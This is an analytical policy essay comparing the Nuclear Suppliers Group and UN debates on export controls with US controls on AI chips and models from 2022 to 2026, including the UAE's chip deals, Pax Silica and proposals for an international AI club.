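China may be sincere in asking for criteria, since it encouraged several rounds of informal talks and submitted a paper to the group. But the November 2016 statement by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives only the general principles that the formula must not discriminate and must not weaken the NPT. It names no standard on inspections, testing or exports that an applicant could try to meet. India therefore cannot know what, short of signing the NPT, would win China's consent.

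## The charge before the United Nations and the evidence on it, 2021 to 2026

While China was asking NSG members for a formula that treated all outsiders alike, it took a broader complaint to the UN General Assembly. The assembly adopted Chinese resolutions on the peaceful use of technology in 2021, 2022, 2024 and December 2026. Developing countries had protested against the supplier groups since the 1970s, but now China, an NSG member, was leading the protest.

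### What the resolutions say

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on this are not binding. The 2024 resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, covers chemical and biological as well as nuclear technology, because the treaties on all three kinds of weapon provide for the "fullest possible exchange" of goods and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

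In that text the assembly urged governments not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". Few governments would defend a restriction that broke a treaty, so they disagree about which restrictions break one. The assembly also expressed concern about "undue and increasing restrictions on exports", and about attempts to impose them through "non-proliferation control arrangements", meaning groups such as the NSG.

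The 2024 text also extends the right to take part in the exchange of nuclear technology, which Article IV of the NPT gives to the treaty's parties. The assembly recognised it as an "inalienable right of all States", which would include India, Israel and Pakistan. Pakistan, one of the sponsors, would gain a claim on nuclear technology without giving up its weapons.

Maletta and colleagues trace how the wording changed. In 2021 and 2022 the assembly was concerned that undue restrictions "persist". By 2024 it said the restrictions were increasing, and added a reference to "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". But it asked less of the supplier groups, which in 2022 it had wanted to be "open to participation by all states". In 2024 it asked only that they be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which leaves the members free to decide whom to admit.

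China also reduced its demands. In 2022 it proposed that governments consider negotiating a universal framework in the General Assembly, and asked for an expert or working group on peaceful uses. In its 2024 position paper it dropped both ideas and asked that developing countries be guaranteed a part in making the rules. The earlier wording had been awkward for China, because a supplier group open to all states would have to admit India, whose application China had been resisting since 2016. The milder wording was probably also easier for other governments to support.

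### Who voted for them

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 163 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 175 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 182 |

China gained 27 votes between 2021 and 2024, but the number of votes against did not fall. Abstentions fell by eight and 19 more countries took part, so most of the net gain came from governments that had not taken part in 2021.

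Chinese diplomacy helped to increase support for the resolution. At a summit in Beijing in September 2024, 53 African countries signed a declaration that committed them to support it. Many of them may have agreed with the resolution anyway, but because of this commitment, the growing majority is only weak evidence that export controls were doing more harm than before.

Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) reports that the assembly's First Committee approved the latest resolution on 31 October 2026, Beijing time. Every member state votes on disarmament texts in this committee before the full assembly does. The full assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December. A foreign ministry spokesman said it had again passed with a high number of votes in favour, according to 万 and 曹's *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026), a report for Xinhua, China's state news agency, that does not give the count.

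In November 2024 the First Committee approved the third resolution by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions. Of the NSG's 48 members, 40 voted against, six voted in favour, and Mexico and Serbia abstained. Of the 132 other countries that took part, 96 voted in favour and only 13 against.

Political alignment explains the votes better than membership of the group does. The six members that voted in favour were Belarus, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa, none of which belongs to NATO or the EU. The 13 outsiders that voted against were Israel and a dozen small European and Pacific states, most of them close to the United States or the EU.

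Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa supported all three resolutions. Brazil abstained in 2022 and voted in favour in 2024, when its term as NSG chair was ending. Argentina went from abstaining to voting against. Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates have all promised to follow the NSG guidelines but voted in favour each time, so their promise doesn't show that they regard the system as fair.

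India abstained on all three resolutions. In 2024 it also voted against two paragraphs, one expressing concern about export restrictions and one encouraging further talks and possible "guiding principles". The full assembly kept both paragraphs, by 92 votes to 54 and 96 to 54, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*.

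In the 1980s India called the export control groups neo-colonial. By 2024 it belonged to three of them and was applying to the fourth, so it had little to gain by condemning them. Its rivalry with China may also explain the vote. Members don't always stop criticizing the groups, however. Brazil and South Africa have done so while belonging to the NSG, which both joined in the 1990s.

### What the two sides argue

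The Non-Aligned Movement sets out its current case in working papers for the NPT's review conferences. It says the treaty requires full-scope safeguards and nothing more, and suppliers should not use their own reading of safeguards to restrict peaceful trade. It wants suppliers to remove "constraints inconsistent with the requirements of the Treaty". It also asks for training, research and material support, and for steady funding of the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps countries use nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and water management.

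The sharpest disagreement is over the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Suppliers in the Vienna Group of Ten, a caucus of mostly Western governments, want every new buyer of nuclear material and equipment to have such a protocol. Egypt told the UN secretary-general in 2022 that it rejected this condition. Brazil considers the protocol an unnecessary burden when the nuclear-weapon states have done so little to disarm.

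The Non-Aligned states are right that the NPT does not mention the protocol, which the IAEA approved only in 1997. But the suppliers have a good practical reason to ask for it. Iraq and North Korea had run secret programmes that ordinary inspections missed, and the IAEA cannot confirm that a state without a protocol has declared all its nuclear material. Of the 182 states with full-scope safeguards at the end of 2024, 142 had a protocol in force, so the condition would affect the other 40.

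Suppliers also deny that they are withholding nuclear technology. The United States has cooperation agreements covering 49 countries, and in 2022 a group of governments started a dialogue on bringing nuclear techniques to developing countries. Maletta and colleagues add that the NSG maintains a technical list that any government can copy for free, which spares smaller countries work they could hardly do alone. But Maletta and colleagues note that the United States intends its agreements to advance its foreign and economic policy. A developing country can therefore be offered plenty of cooperation that comes with political expectations.

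Other governments raised different complaints in the debate. Saudi Arabia objected to agreements outside the NPT that obstruct developing countries' access to technology. Cuba and Iran used the debate to attack American and European sanctions. Quarrels over sharing vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic had intensified a similar dispute under the treaty on biological weapons. Because the resolutions combine all these grievances, a country's vote in favour is weak evidence of how much the NSG in particular has harmed that country.

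### Is the complaint really about chips?

Several governments and commentators think China's main target is American controls on advanced technology, above all chips and the machines that make them. The United States says the controls keep such technology from the Chinese military, and cites China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces are meant to benefit from civilian industry. American officials have also described export controls as a way to stay ahead in important technologies, which is closer to the motive critics attribute to a cartel. In December 2022 China requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization over the chip controls.

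The timing only partly fits this reading. China put forward its first resolution in 2021, before the broad American chip controls of October 2022, although Washington had already restricted sales to individual Chinese firms such as Huawei. The later resolutions fit it better. The 2024 text added the passage on unilateral measures, and in that year's debate more of the suppliers openly said that China was mainly motivated by its trade grievances.

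China itself now makes the connection with AI. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued, in a statement that also set out principles for military AI, that non-proliferation should not undermine any country's right to the peaceful use of science and technology. After the vote in December 2026, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that AI and other new technologies were developing rapidly while the gap between North and South kept widening. He condemned governments that misuse export controls to build a technological "iron curtain".

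Egypt's objection to the additional protocol is just as strong even if China cares mostly about chips. China's motives matter more for judging the remedy, because a government that wants its rivals to lift their controls does not necessarily want developing countries to write the rules. China has asked for less on that point since 2022.

Reitmann (2023) calls the claim that export controls conflict with development "disinformation" that China and Russia spread to weaken acceptance of Western controls. He thinks the claim is easy to disprove because EU governments blocked only 0.03% of total exports in 2020.

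### What the refusal figures leave out

EU governments refused 813 licences for dual-use exports in 2022, and the refused sales were worth 0.04% of all the goods the EU sold abroad. That share is small partly because it is measured against all EU exports, including goods such as cars and wine that no one would expect to be refused a licence. It would be more useful to compare refusals with applications to export controlled goods. If such goods made up 2% of EU exports, for instance, the refused sales would equal 2% of the trade in them.

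The figures also cover every kind of dual-use item. The EU does not break down refusals by category, so the 813 refusals could include very few for nuclear goods or several hundred. The figures also exclude the United States, Russia and China as suppliers. Reitmann's number is therefore good evidence that EU export controls allow most trade, but it shows little about how the NSG's members treat a developing country that wants sensitive nuclear technology.

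The largest omission from a count of refusals is the applications that are never made. Before 2008 an American company had no reason to seek a licence to sell India a reactor, because American law and the NSG's rules both prohibited the sale. This almost total restriction would therefore have produced hardly any refusals. Today a country without an additional protocol has equally little reason to ask for an enrichment plant. Firms may also turn a customer away without consulting their government if they expect months of paperwork or fear for their reputation.

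Officials can also discourage a sale informally, or take so long to approve it that the buyer goes elsewhere. A count of refusals misses these cases, so it can understate the harm. It can also overstate the harm, because a refused buyer may be able to get the same goods from another supplier or on different terms. To measure the harm, researchers would need to ask firms and buyers about sales they had abandoned, and compare the prices and delays that different countries face.

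The NSG said in 2022 that its members had refused listed items to "few NPT parties", and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded programmes. If this is accurate, it counts against the idea that members routinely deny nuclear goods to ordinary developing countries. Members could let outsiders check it without naming firms or products if they published the number of refusals each year, broken down by type of item and the buyer's safeguards status.

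### Effects on power programmes and trade

Several studies, one of them covering 166 countries, examine why some countries that want nuclear power build it and others do not. According to Maletta and colleagues' summary, these studies mostly explain the difference by domestic politics and economics and by shocks such as reactor accidents. They do not give the NSG or national export controls a large role in the failures.

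India's experience supports the same conclusion. The 2008 waiver lifted the main restriction on selling reactors to India, but liability law and cost still kept most foreign builders away. This is useful evidence because the restriction changed while much else about India stayed the same.

However, the studies and the Indian case concern reactors, which suppliers are generally eager to sell to countries under full-scope safeguards. They offer much less evidence on enrichment and reprocessing, where suppliers are expected under the guidelines to show restraint even towards buyers in good standing. A country can have a successful power programme and still depend on others for its fuel. South Africa's interest in exporting enriched uranium shows why some governments care about access to enrichment as well as reactors.

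The suppliers can also make the more ambitious argument that export controls help a country's trade. Recent studies cited by Maletta and colleagues find that countries that adopt controls tend to import and export more high-technology and dual-use goods. Officials in some countries that recently introduced controls also report that such trade increased. A supplier may be more willing to sell to a country that can stop the goods from being re-exported to a weapons programme.

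The causation could also run the other way. Countries with growing electronics or machine-tool industries have more reason to adopt controls, and governments that sign one trade-related agreement often sign others. A correlation cannot separate these effects. A better test would follow similar countries, some that introduced controls and some that did not, over several years to see whether their trade diverged only after the controls began.

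Even if controls do increase trade, this only partly answers the critics. Suppliers would be rewarding countries for adopting rules that those countries did not write, and countries that declined would lose business. The buyers may well be better off adopting the rules, but they would still have reason to complain that they had no say in them.

### Do the controls slow weapons programmes?

The case for the supplier groups rests mostly on security, so a modest loss of trade would be justified if the groups delayed the spread of weapons. Most of the states in Eliza Gheorghe's count of nuclear powers had acquired their weapons before the NSG first met in 1975, which is encouraging.

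It is unclear how much export controls helped keep the number of nuclear states small, because other things changed at about the same time. The NPT had come into force in 1970, many countries able to build a bomb relied on American protection, and Washington stopped some of the most worrying sales by threatening the buyers directly.

Individual programmes show more clearly how controls work. Export controls delayed Brazil's satellite launcher and India's cryogenic engine for years, but both were space projects, and India could develop its Agni missile without the engine.

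Pakistan lost the reprocessing plant that France had agreed to sell it, but it still built centrifuges with the help of goods that were not on the lists. Iraq exploited the same kind of gap. These cases do not show that better lists would have failed.

Controls can also encourage a country to make what it cannot buy, as India did with its missiles. A supplier that refuses a sale may delay the buyer for several years and then lose any influence over how the buyer uses its home-made version.

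Comparing countries that suppliers refused with countries they did not would make the controls look worse than they are. Suppliers refuse the states most determined to get weapons, and those states are the most likely to succeed anyway. A fair comparison would require estimating how quickly Pakistan, for example, would have built a bomb with open access to foreign plants, which nobody can observe.

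Delay can be valuable even when it does not stop a programme directly. Argentina's Condor missile was still unfinished when a civilian government decided to give it up. If the air force had already had a working missile, the government might have found it harder to scrap. The evidence suggests that controls can delay countries that depend on foreign parts, but they have done much less against countries with strong domestic industries or a willing supplier outside the rules.

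### Profit, control and status

The charge that the supplier groups act as a cartel to protect their members' profits is mostly wrong about reactors. Suppliers compete to sell them, studies of nuclear power programmes find other obstacles, and the exporters with the most to gain wanted to open the Indian market. The charge remains plausible for satellite launchers and for enrichment and reprocessing, where countries with established industries have asked others to hold back. But those countries also have a good security reason to ask this, and without figures on prices and refusals nobody can say how much profit also motivates them.

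Maletta and colleagues argue that critics should direct most of their complaints about political control at individual governments, because the NSG makes no joint decisions on licences and does not restrict named countries. That is fair for everyday licensing, although governments share their refusals, so one government's decision matters to the others.

The defence does not work for admissions and exemptions, because the members decide those together. Italy held up India's entry to the MTCR over an unrelated dispute, and the NSG exempted India by name while leaving Pakistan under the general rule. Pakistan's proliferation record could justify different treatment, but not the absence of a standard it could try to meet. The charge of political control is therefore correct about some decisions on admissions and exemptions, but unproven for ordinary export licences.

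The complaint about status is correct. Members write the rules and expect outsiders to follow them without a vote. Reitmann considers it a misperception that the guidelines favour members, and he is right that members face the same formal conditions when they buy. But members can shape those conditions, as Brazil and Argentina did in 2011 when they secured an alternative to the additional protocol. This inequality remains even if there is a good reason to keep the group small.

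The NSG could reduce some of its secrecy with little effort. Reitmann proposes that it publish its plenary agendas and members' prepared statements, and announce when its technical groups will meet, so that outsiders can comment on proposals before the members adopt them. A few governments have resisted similar ideas before. He expects the strongest resistance to come from China and Russia, although both have voted for resolutions calling on the groups to be transparent. Since 2022 the members have several times failed to agree even on the short public statement that normally follows their annual plenary.

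## Early bargains over access to AI chips and models, 2022 to 2026

The United States alone makes many of the decisions about who may buy advanced AI chips or use the strongest models, and since 2022 other governments have had to bargain with it for access. No group of governments yet makes these decisions jointly.

### Why one government can control chips

In the 1950s, India could play British, French, American and Soviet offers of reactors off against one another. A government that wants to train a large AI model today has much less choice. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for this, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes a supply chain that spans many countries but is highly specialised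 at each step.

Washington also claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or machinery, so it can stop a sale from Taiwan without anyone else's consent. An outsider therefore bargains with one government instead of the NSG's 48, and no third country can hold up the deal as China has held up India's entry into the NSG. But Washington can also change its terms at any time.

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refused them. A year later it tightened the limits and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, partly to stop chips reaching China through them. The 2023 rules also cover companies anywhere in the world that have a Chinese parent. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the rules still cover such companies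 in places like Singapore and Malaysia, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

American export rules still sort countries partly by their place in the older supplier groups. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that the UAE needed chip licences because it was on a list of countries that raise missile concerns. Washington also keeps a list of NSG members but leaves off China, Russia and Belarus, which belong to the group, so membership evidently doesn't oblige other members to trust a country.

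### The three tiers of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule on AI exports worldwide. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies from the restrictions, barred exports to adversaries such as China and Russia, and capped exports to about 120 other countries.

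The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) capped imports by most countries in the middle tier at the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, and companies that met American security standards could buy more. The framework also put a new control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it.

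These caps looked more like a cartel's quotas than anything in the NSG guidelines. But one government set them rather than a group of competing sellers, and Nvidia opposed them because it stood to lose sales.

The middle tier included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states. India, Poland and Switzerland objected. The European Commission also objected, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland and Switzerland belonged to both the NSG and the MTCR, and Poland was also a NATO ally. Poland still ranked below Germany, although goods move freely between the two countries. Washington listed the top-tier countries by name and published no criteria that Poland could have met to join them.

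On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, President Donald Trump's administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The administration told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The objections may have helped, but the change of president and the chip industry's opposition probably mattered more.

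The worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026, but the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), enforces it against a shorter list of countries. Poland and Switzerland can buy freely because of this enforcement policy, which would presumably be easier to reverse than a rule.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists several possible replacements, from a stricter global system to controls aimed at smuggling hotspots. Washington has instead mostly made separate decisions about particular countries. Middle-tier governments escaped the caps but lost the old rule's written terms for getting more chips.

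The United States has loosened its controls even for China, their main target. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to buyers in China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to show that the sale will not delay any American order. It also limits shipments of a chip to China to half of those to customers in the United States, and requires an American laboratory to test the chips first.

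BIS said the change was needed to maintain American "technological superiority". Some of the conditions, such as screening remote users of the chips, plainly concern security. The limit of one half and the priority for American buyers protect an economic lead as well. These two conditions are better evidence for the profit version of the cartel charge than most of the nuclear record, although a lead in AI also has military value.

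### What the UAE gave and what it got

The UAE bargained mainly through G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. G42 had built its infrastructure with Chinese companies such as Huawei, and American officials feared that China would get access to American chips through G42. The table mainly follows the sequence in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

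| Date | What the UAE or G42 gave | What it received | What stayed conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Removal of Huawei equipment; audit rights for Microsoft | $1.5 billion from Microsoft | Chips still needed licences |
| May 2025 | Investment in American data centres to match its own | Framework for a 5-gigawatt campus and, reportedly, 500,000 chips a year | Each export still needed approval |
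| November 2025 | A compliance system that Washington approved | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 | Security terms; further sales needed new licences |
| February 2026 | Monitoring of G42's data centres to American specifications | No new permission announced | Access still depended on licences |
| July 2026 | Support in the war with Iran | Licence-free chips for the government and approved companies | G42's approval ends in April 2027 |

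G42's first concession probably weakened its position later. Huawei also makes AI chips, and having just removed Huawei's equipment, G42 could not easily threaten to go back. France got good terms in 1975 because it could keep selling reactors without the other suppliers, whereas the UAE gave up much of its outside option before it had a firm promise of chips.

The UAE still had money, energy and land to offer. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* reports that the supply of 500,000 chips a year was to run until 2027, with a possible extension to 2030. A fifth of the chips were for G42, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report on the UAE's dealings with the Trump family.

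The chips reached the UAE slowly. The US first approved exports to American companies working there, such as Microsoft, whose president spoke of "very strict conditions", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. G42 got its own approval on 19 November 2025, for about a third of its reported yearly share.

In January 2026 G42's chief executive said the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of the campus into operation. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, promises the first 500 megawatts during 2026. Neither figure shows how many chips had arrived. The 500 megawatts would be only a tenth of the planned campus.

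The UAE also accepted an unusual kind of inspection. G42 agreed to build a system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its data centres in breach of US export rules. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it "unprecedented". The inspectors would come from the supplier's own government, rather than from an international body like the IAEA, which inspects India's civilian reactors. The Senate Democrats, however, worry that G42 is helping to write the standards for judging its own conduct.

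### A permission with an end date

On 10 July 2026 BIS took the UAE off the missile list and moved it into the group that includes India, South Korea and many European countries. Emirati government agencies can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence. So can G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every other company in the UAE still needs a licence or a place on the approved list. The commerce secretary answers each application within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and weighing American security and foreign policy interests.

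The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. By then they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets this as moving their headquarters to the United States. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to establish a new company in the United States.

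India got much better terms in 2008 than the UAE has. Its waiver has no end date, and any of its suppliers in the NSG can block the group from withdrawing it. India also kept full ownership of its nuclear industry. The UAE has to satisfy only one government, which made permission quicker to get, but nobody can stop that government from withdrawing it.

In the July rule, BIS cited the UAE's export controls, its investment in the United States and its "key role" in the American campaign against Iran. Only the export controls bear directly on whether chips might leak to China. According to TNW, The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. Washington has therefore traded access to chips for military and economic favours more openly than the NSG's members ever traded access to reactors.

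The Senate Democrats also suspect a private favour. Four days before Trump's inauguration, investors linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for half a billion dollars. Helberg rejected the suggestion at a congressional hearing, arguing that Washington wants to export AI chips anyway.

The timing of the purchase is suspicious but does not show that it won any favours. One of the supposed favours, the withdrawal of the tier rule, helped about 120 countries. The approvals for G42 fit the accusation better, but the UAE's investments and its help in the war could also explain them.

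Saudi Arabia has followed a similar path, so far with less success. Humain, its state-backed AI company, won approval in November 2025 for as many chips as G42, but the July 2026 rule covered only the UAE. Both countries rely heavily on Nvidia, and *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock 2026) reports that recent turmoil at the company threatens their plans. Depending on few suppliers thus exposes a buyer to commercial as well as political risk.

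### How Pax Silica chose its members

The closest thing to a club is Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some commentators call it a "club" that could enforce chokepoints in chip production, but sees it more as a way to promote American technology.

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Eleven months earlier, the US AI diffusion rule had placed Israel and Singapore in its middle tier for access to chips.

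The declaration, attached in full to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), contains no entry criteria, control list, voting rule or duty to refuse a sale. The signatories promise only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", a term they don't define.

American officials explain their choice of members by what each country can contribute. When Norway was about to become the 15th member of Pax Silica, Helberg cited its sovereign wealth fund and critical minerals (Banjo, 2026, *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group*). In June 2026 Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission joined, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to sign the same week (Jewish Insider, 2026, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*).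 By August the declaration had 25 signatories.

The NSG took almost two decades to grow from seven members to 29. Pax Silica could grow faster partly because new signatories of its declaration gain no formal power over anyone's exports, whereas a new NSG member gains a veto.

Members hoped for more than that. In *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, BowerGroupAsia expected them to get advanced chips and some relief from export controls. The UAE had signed by February 2026 but still needed licences until July, when BIS lifted the requirement, citing reasons other than the signing. Signing may have helped behind the scenes, but it did not itself change what the UAE could legally buy.

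Washington invited India, which was not among the founders, to join in January 2026. India signed the declaration and what The Wire calls a bilateral addendum on 20 February, during an AI summit in New Delhi. The text in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) commits the two governments to light regulation, joint work on energy and minerals, and cooperation on "access to compute and processors for AI". It does not mention a number of chips, a deadline or an exemption from any rule.

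India did not get better wording than others, either. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is similar to the Indian text but broader, and 35 countries had signed such a statement by August 2026. Its signatories intend to "expand access to AI compute", which is slightly stronger than the phrase India obtained. They also mention open-source models and joint exports of AI technology, which the Indian text does not.

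India also had less to gain than in 2008, because BIS was not enforcing a chip licence requirement against it when India signed. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, sees the deal as an exchange of India's large market and its engineers for access to more advanced AI. India neither gave up nor gained much on paper. But it signed a declaration that the founders had already adopted without it, much as buyers once had to accept the London suppliers' guidelines.

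### When Washington switched off a model

Until 2026 these bargains were mostly about chips. On 12 June that year, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic presumably withdrew the models from everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

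Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary", because the government had set no threshold for danger and carried out no formal tests. Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first limited access to its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

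Foreign customers lost access to the Anthropic models regardless of how close their governments were to Washington, and they had no way to prepare. India stockpiled uranium in case its fuel supply was cut off, and a chip keeps working after the seller stops deliveries. But a customer loses a model that runs on the developer's computers as soon as the developer closes access.

Trump had signed an executive order that June on a "voluntary framework" for the strongest models. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a group led by the National Security Agency was to design the framework, and that developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that Trump could not have made this compulsory without relying on an existing law or getting a new one from Congress. Export law already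 gives the government power over foreign access, so foreign users are likely to face restrictions first.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That fits the events of June, when a developer saw what could happen to a model the government disliked. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, is suing for information about the rules, according to Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

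Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that wants early access to test a model for its own safety has no published rule to apply under. The NSG was just as secretive at first, but it published its guidelines within three years.

### What China offers instead

China has tried to speak for countries that fear exclusion. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries. Such a body could give these countries a say in rules that the United States now writes alone or with its partners, though it would not by itself supply them with chips.

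A year earlier the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to use AI. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and it passed by consensus with American support, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. China's resolutions on the peaceful use of technology, by contrast, have always split the assembly. The AI resolution also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", but the wording was general enough for Washington to accept while keeping its chip controls.

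Chinese open-weight models are more immediately useful to outsiders. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. Developers lose control of a model once its weights are public (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A government that has stored a copy can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing later decides. The American framework does not cover open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026).

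These models strengthen an outsider's position only up to a point. The best are some months behind the strongest American models. Running a large model for millions of people takes many advanced chips, so a country that downloads Kimi may still need Nvidia chips and the US government's permission to buy them.

The supply of free models may not last either. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. But Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many Qwen models, has not published those of its Max models, such as Qwen3-Max. According to TNW, China has been considering export controls on its own models and chips. Such controls could stop outsiders from getting new weights, although they could not recall the weights outsiders already have.

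## How outsiders might bargain their way into an AI club

Since 2023, researchers have published several plans for an AI club, but governments have not yet formed one. The plans describe members' obligations in detail, but include less about how a country that was not a founder could join or what it could ask for in return.

### What the plans offer latecomers

Several plans would admit a country to the club once it was certified. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to license the training of large models and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Civil aviation already works similarly. The United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's government does not enforce international safety standards.

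Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. In the strongest version, a country would have to write these trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. A government would then have to change its law before it could exempt a friendly country, which would make an exemption like India's harder to arrange.

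The organisation would also offer to monitor companies for governments that could not afford an expert regulator. But Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. A country could therefore meet every standard and still be refused, much as NSG members may refuse a buyer in good standing with the NPT.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

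In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests a club led by the United States and its democratic allies but open to "most states that are willing to abide by" its terms. Members would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits with poorer members and keep dangerous AI from non-members. A member that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to chips and models. O'Keefe wants the countries that would receive the benefits to help design the club from the beginning, whereas the suppliers who met in London in 1975 invited no customers.

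In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer latecomers much less influence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. Their draft treaty would ban the largest training runs everywhere, including in the United States and China. Countries outside the treaty could not own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence.

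Almost any country could sign, but the United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, which would decide by consensus. Others would get seats according to their "relative negotiation advantages". American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve every medium-sized training run in any member country. For Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, Scher and colleagues suggest a form of adherence. Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the NPT.

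A different approach is to ration chips among all buyers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes export quotas that would take a country's development into account as well as safety, under a body convened by the G7, the OECD or the UN. The choice of convener would matter a lot to outsiders, since the UN is the only one of the three that most of them belong to.

### The NSG as a model and as a warning

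*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) holds up the NSG as an example for AI. It proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, licensing each sale and recording where every chip is. Buyers who had complied for long enough could earn an exemption if they reported every resale. The paper credits export controls with helping to keep catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. The nuclear record supports only the weaker claim that controls delayed some programmes.

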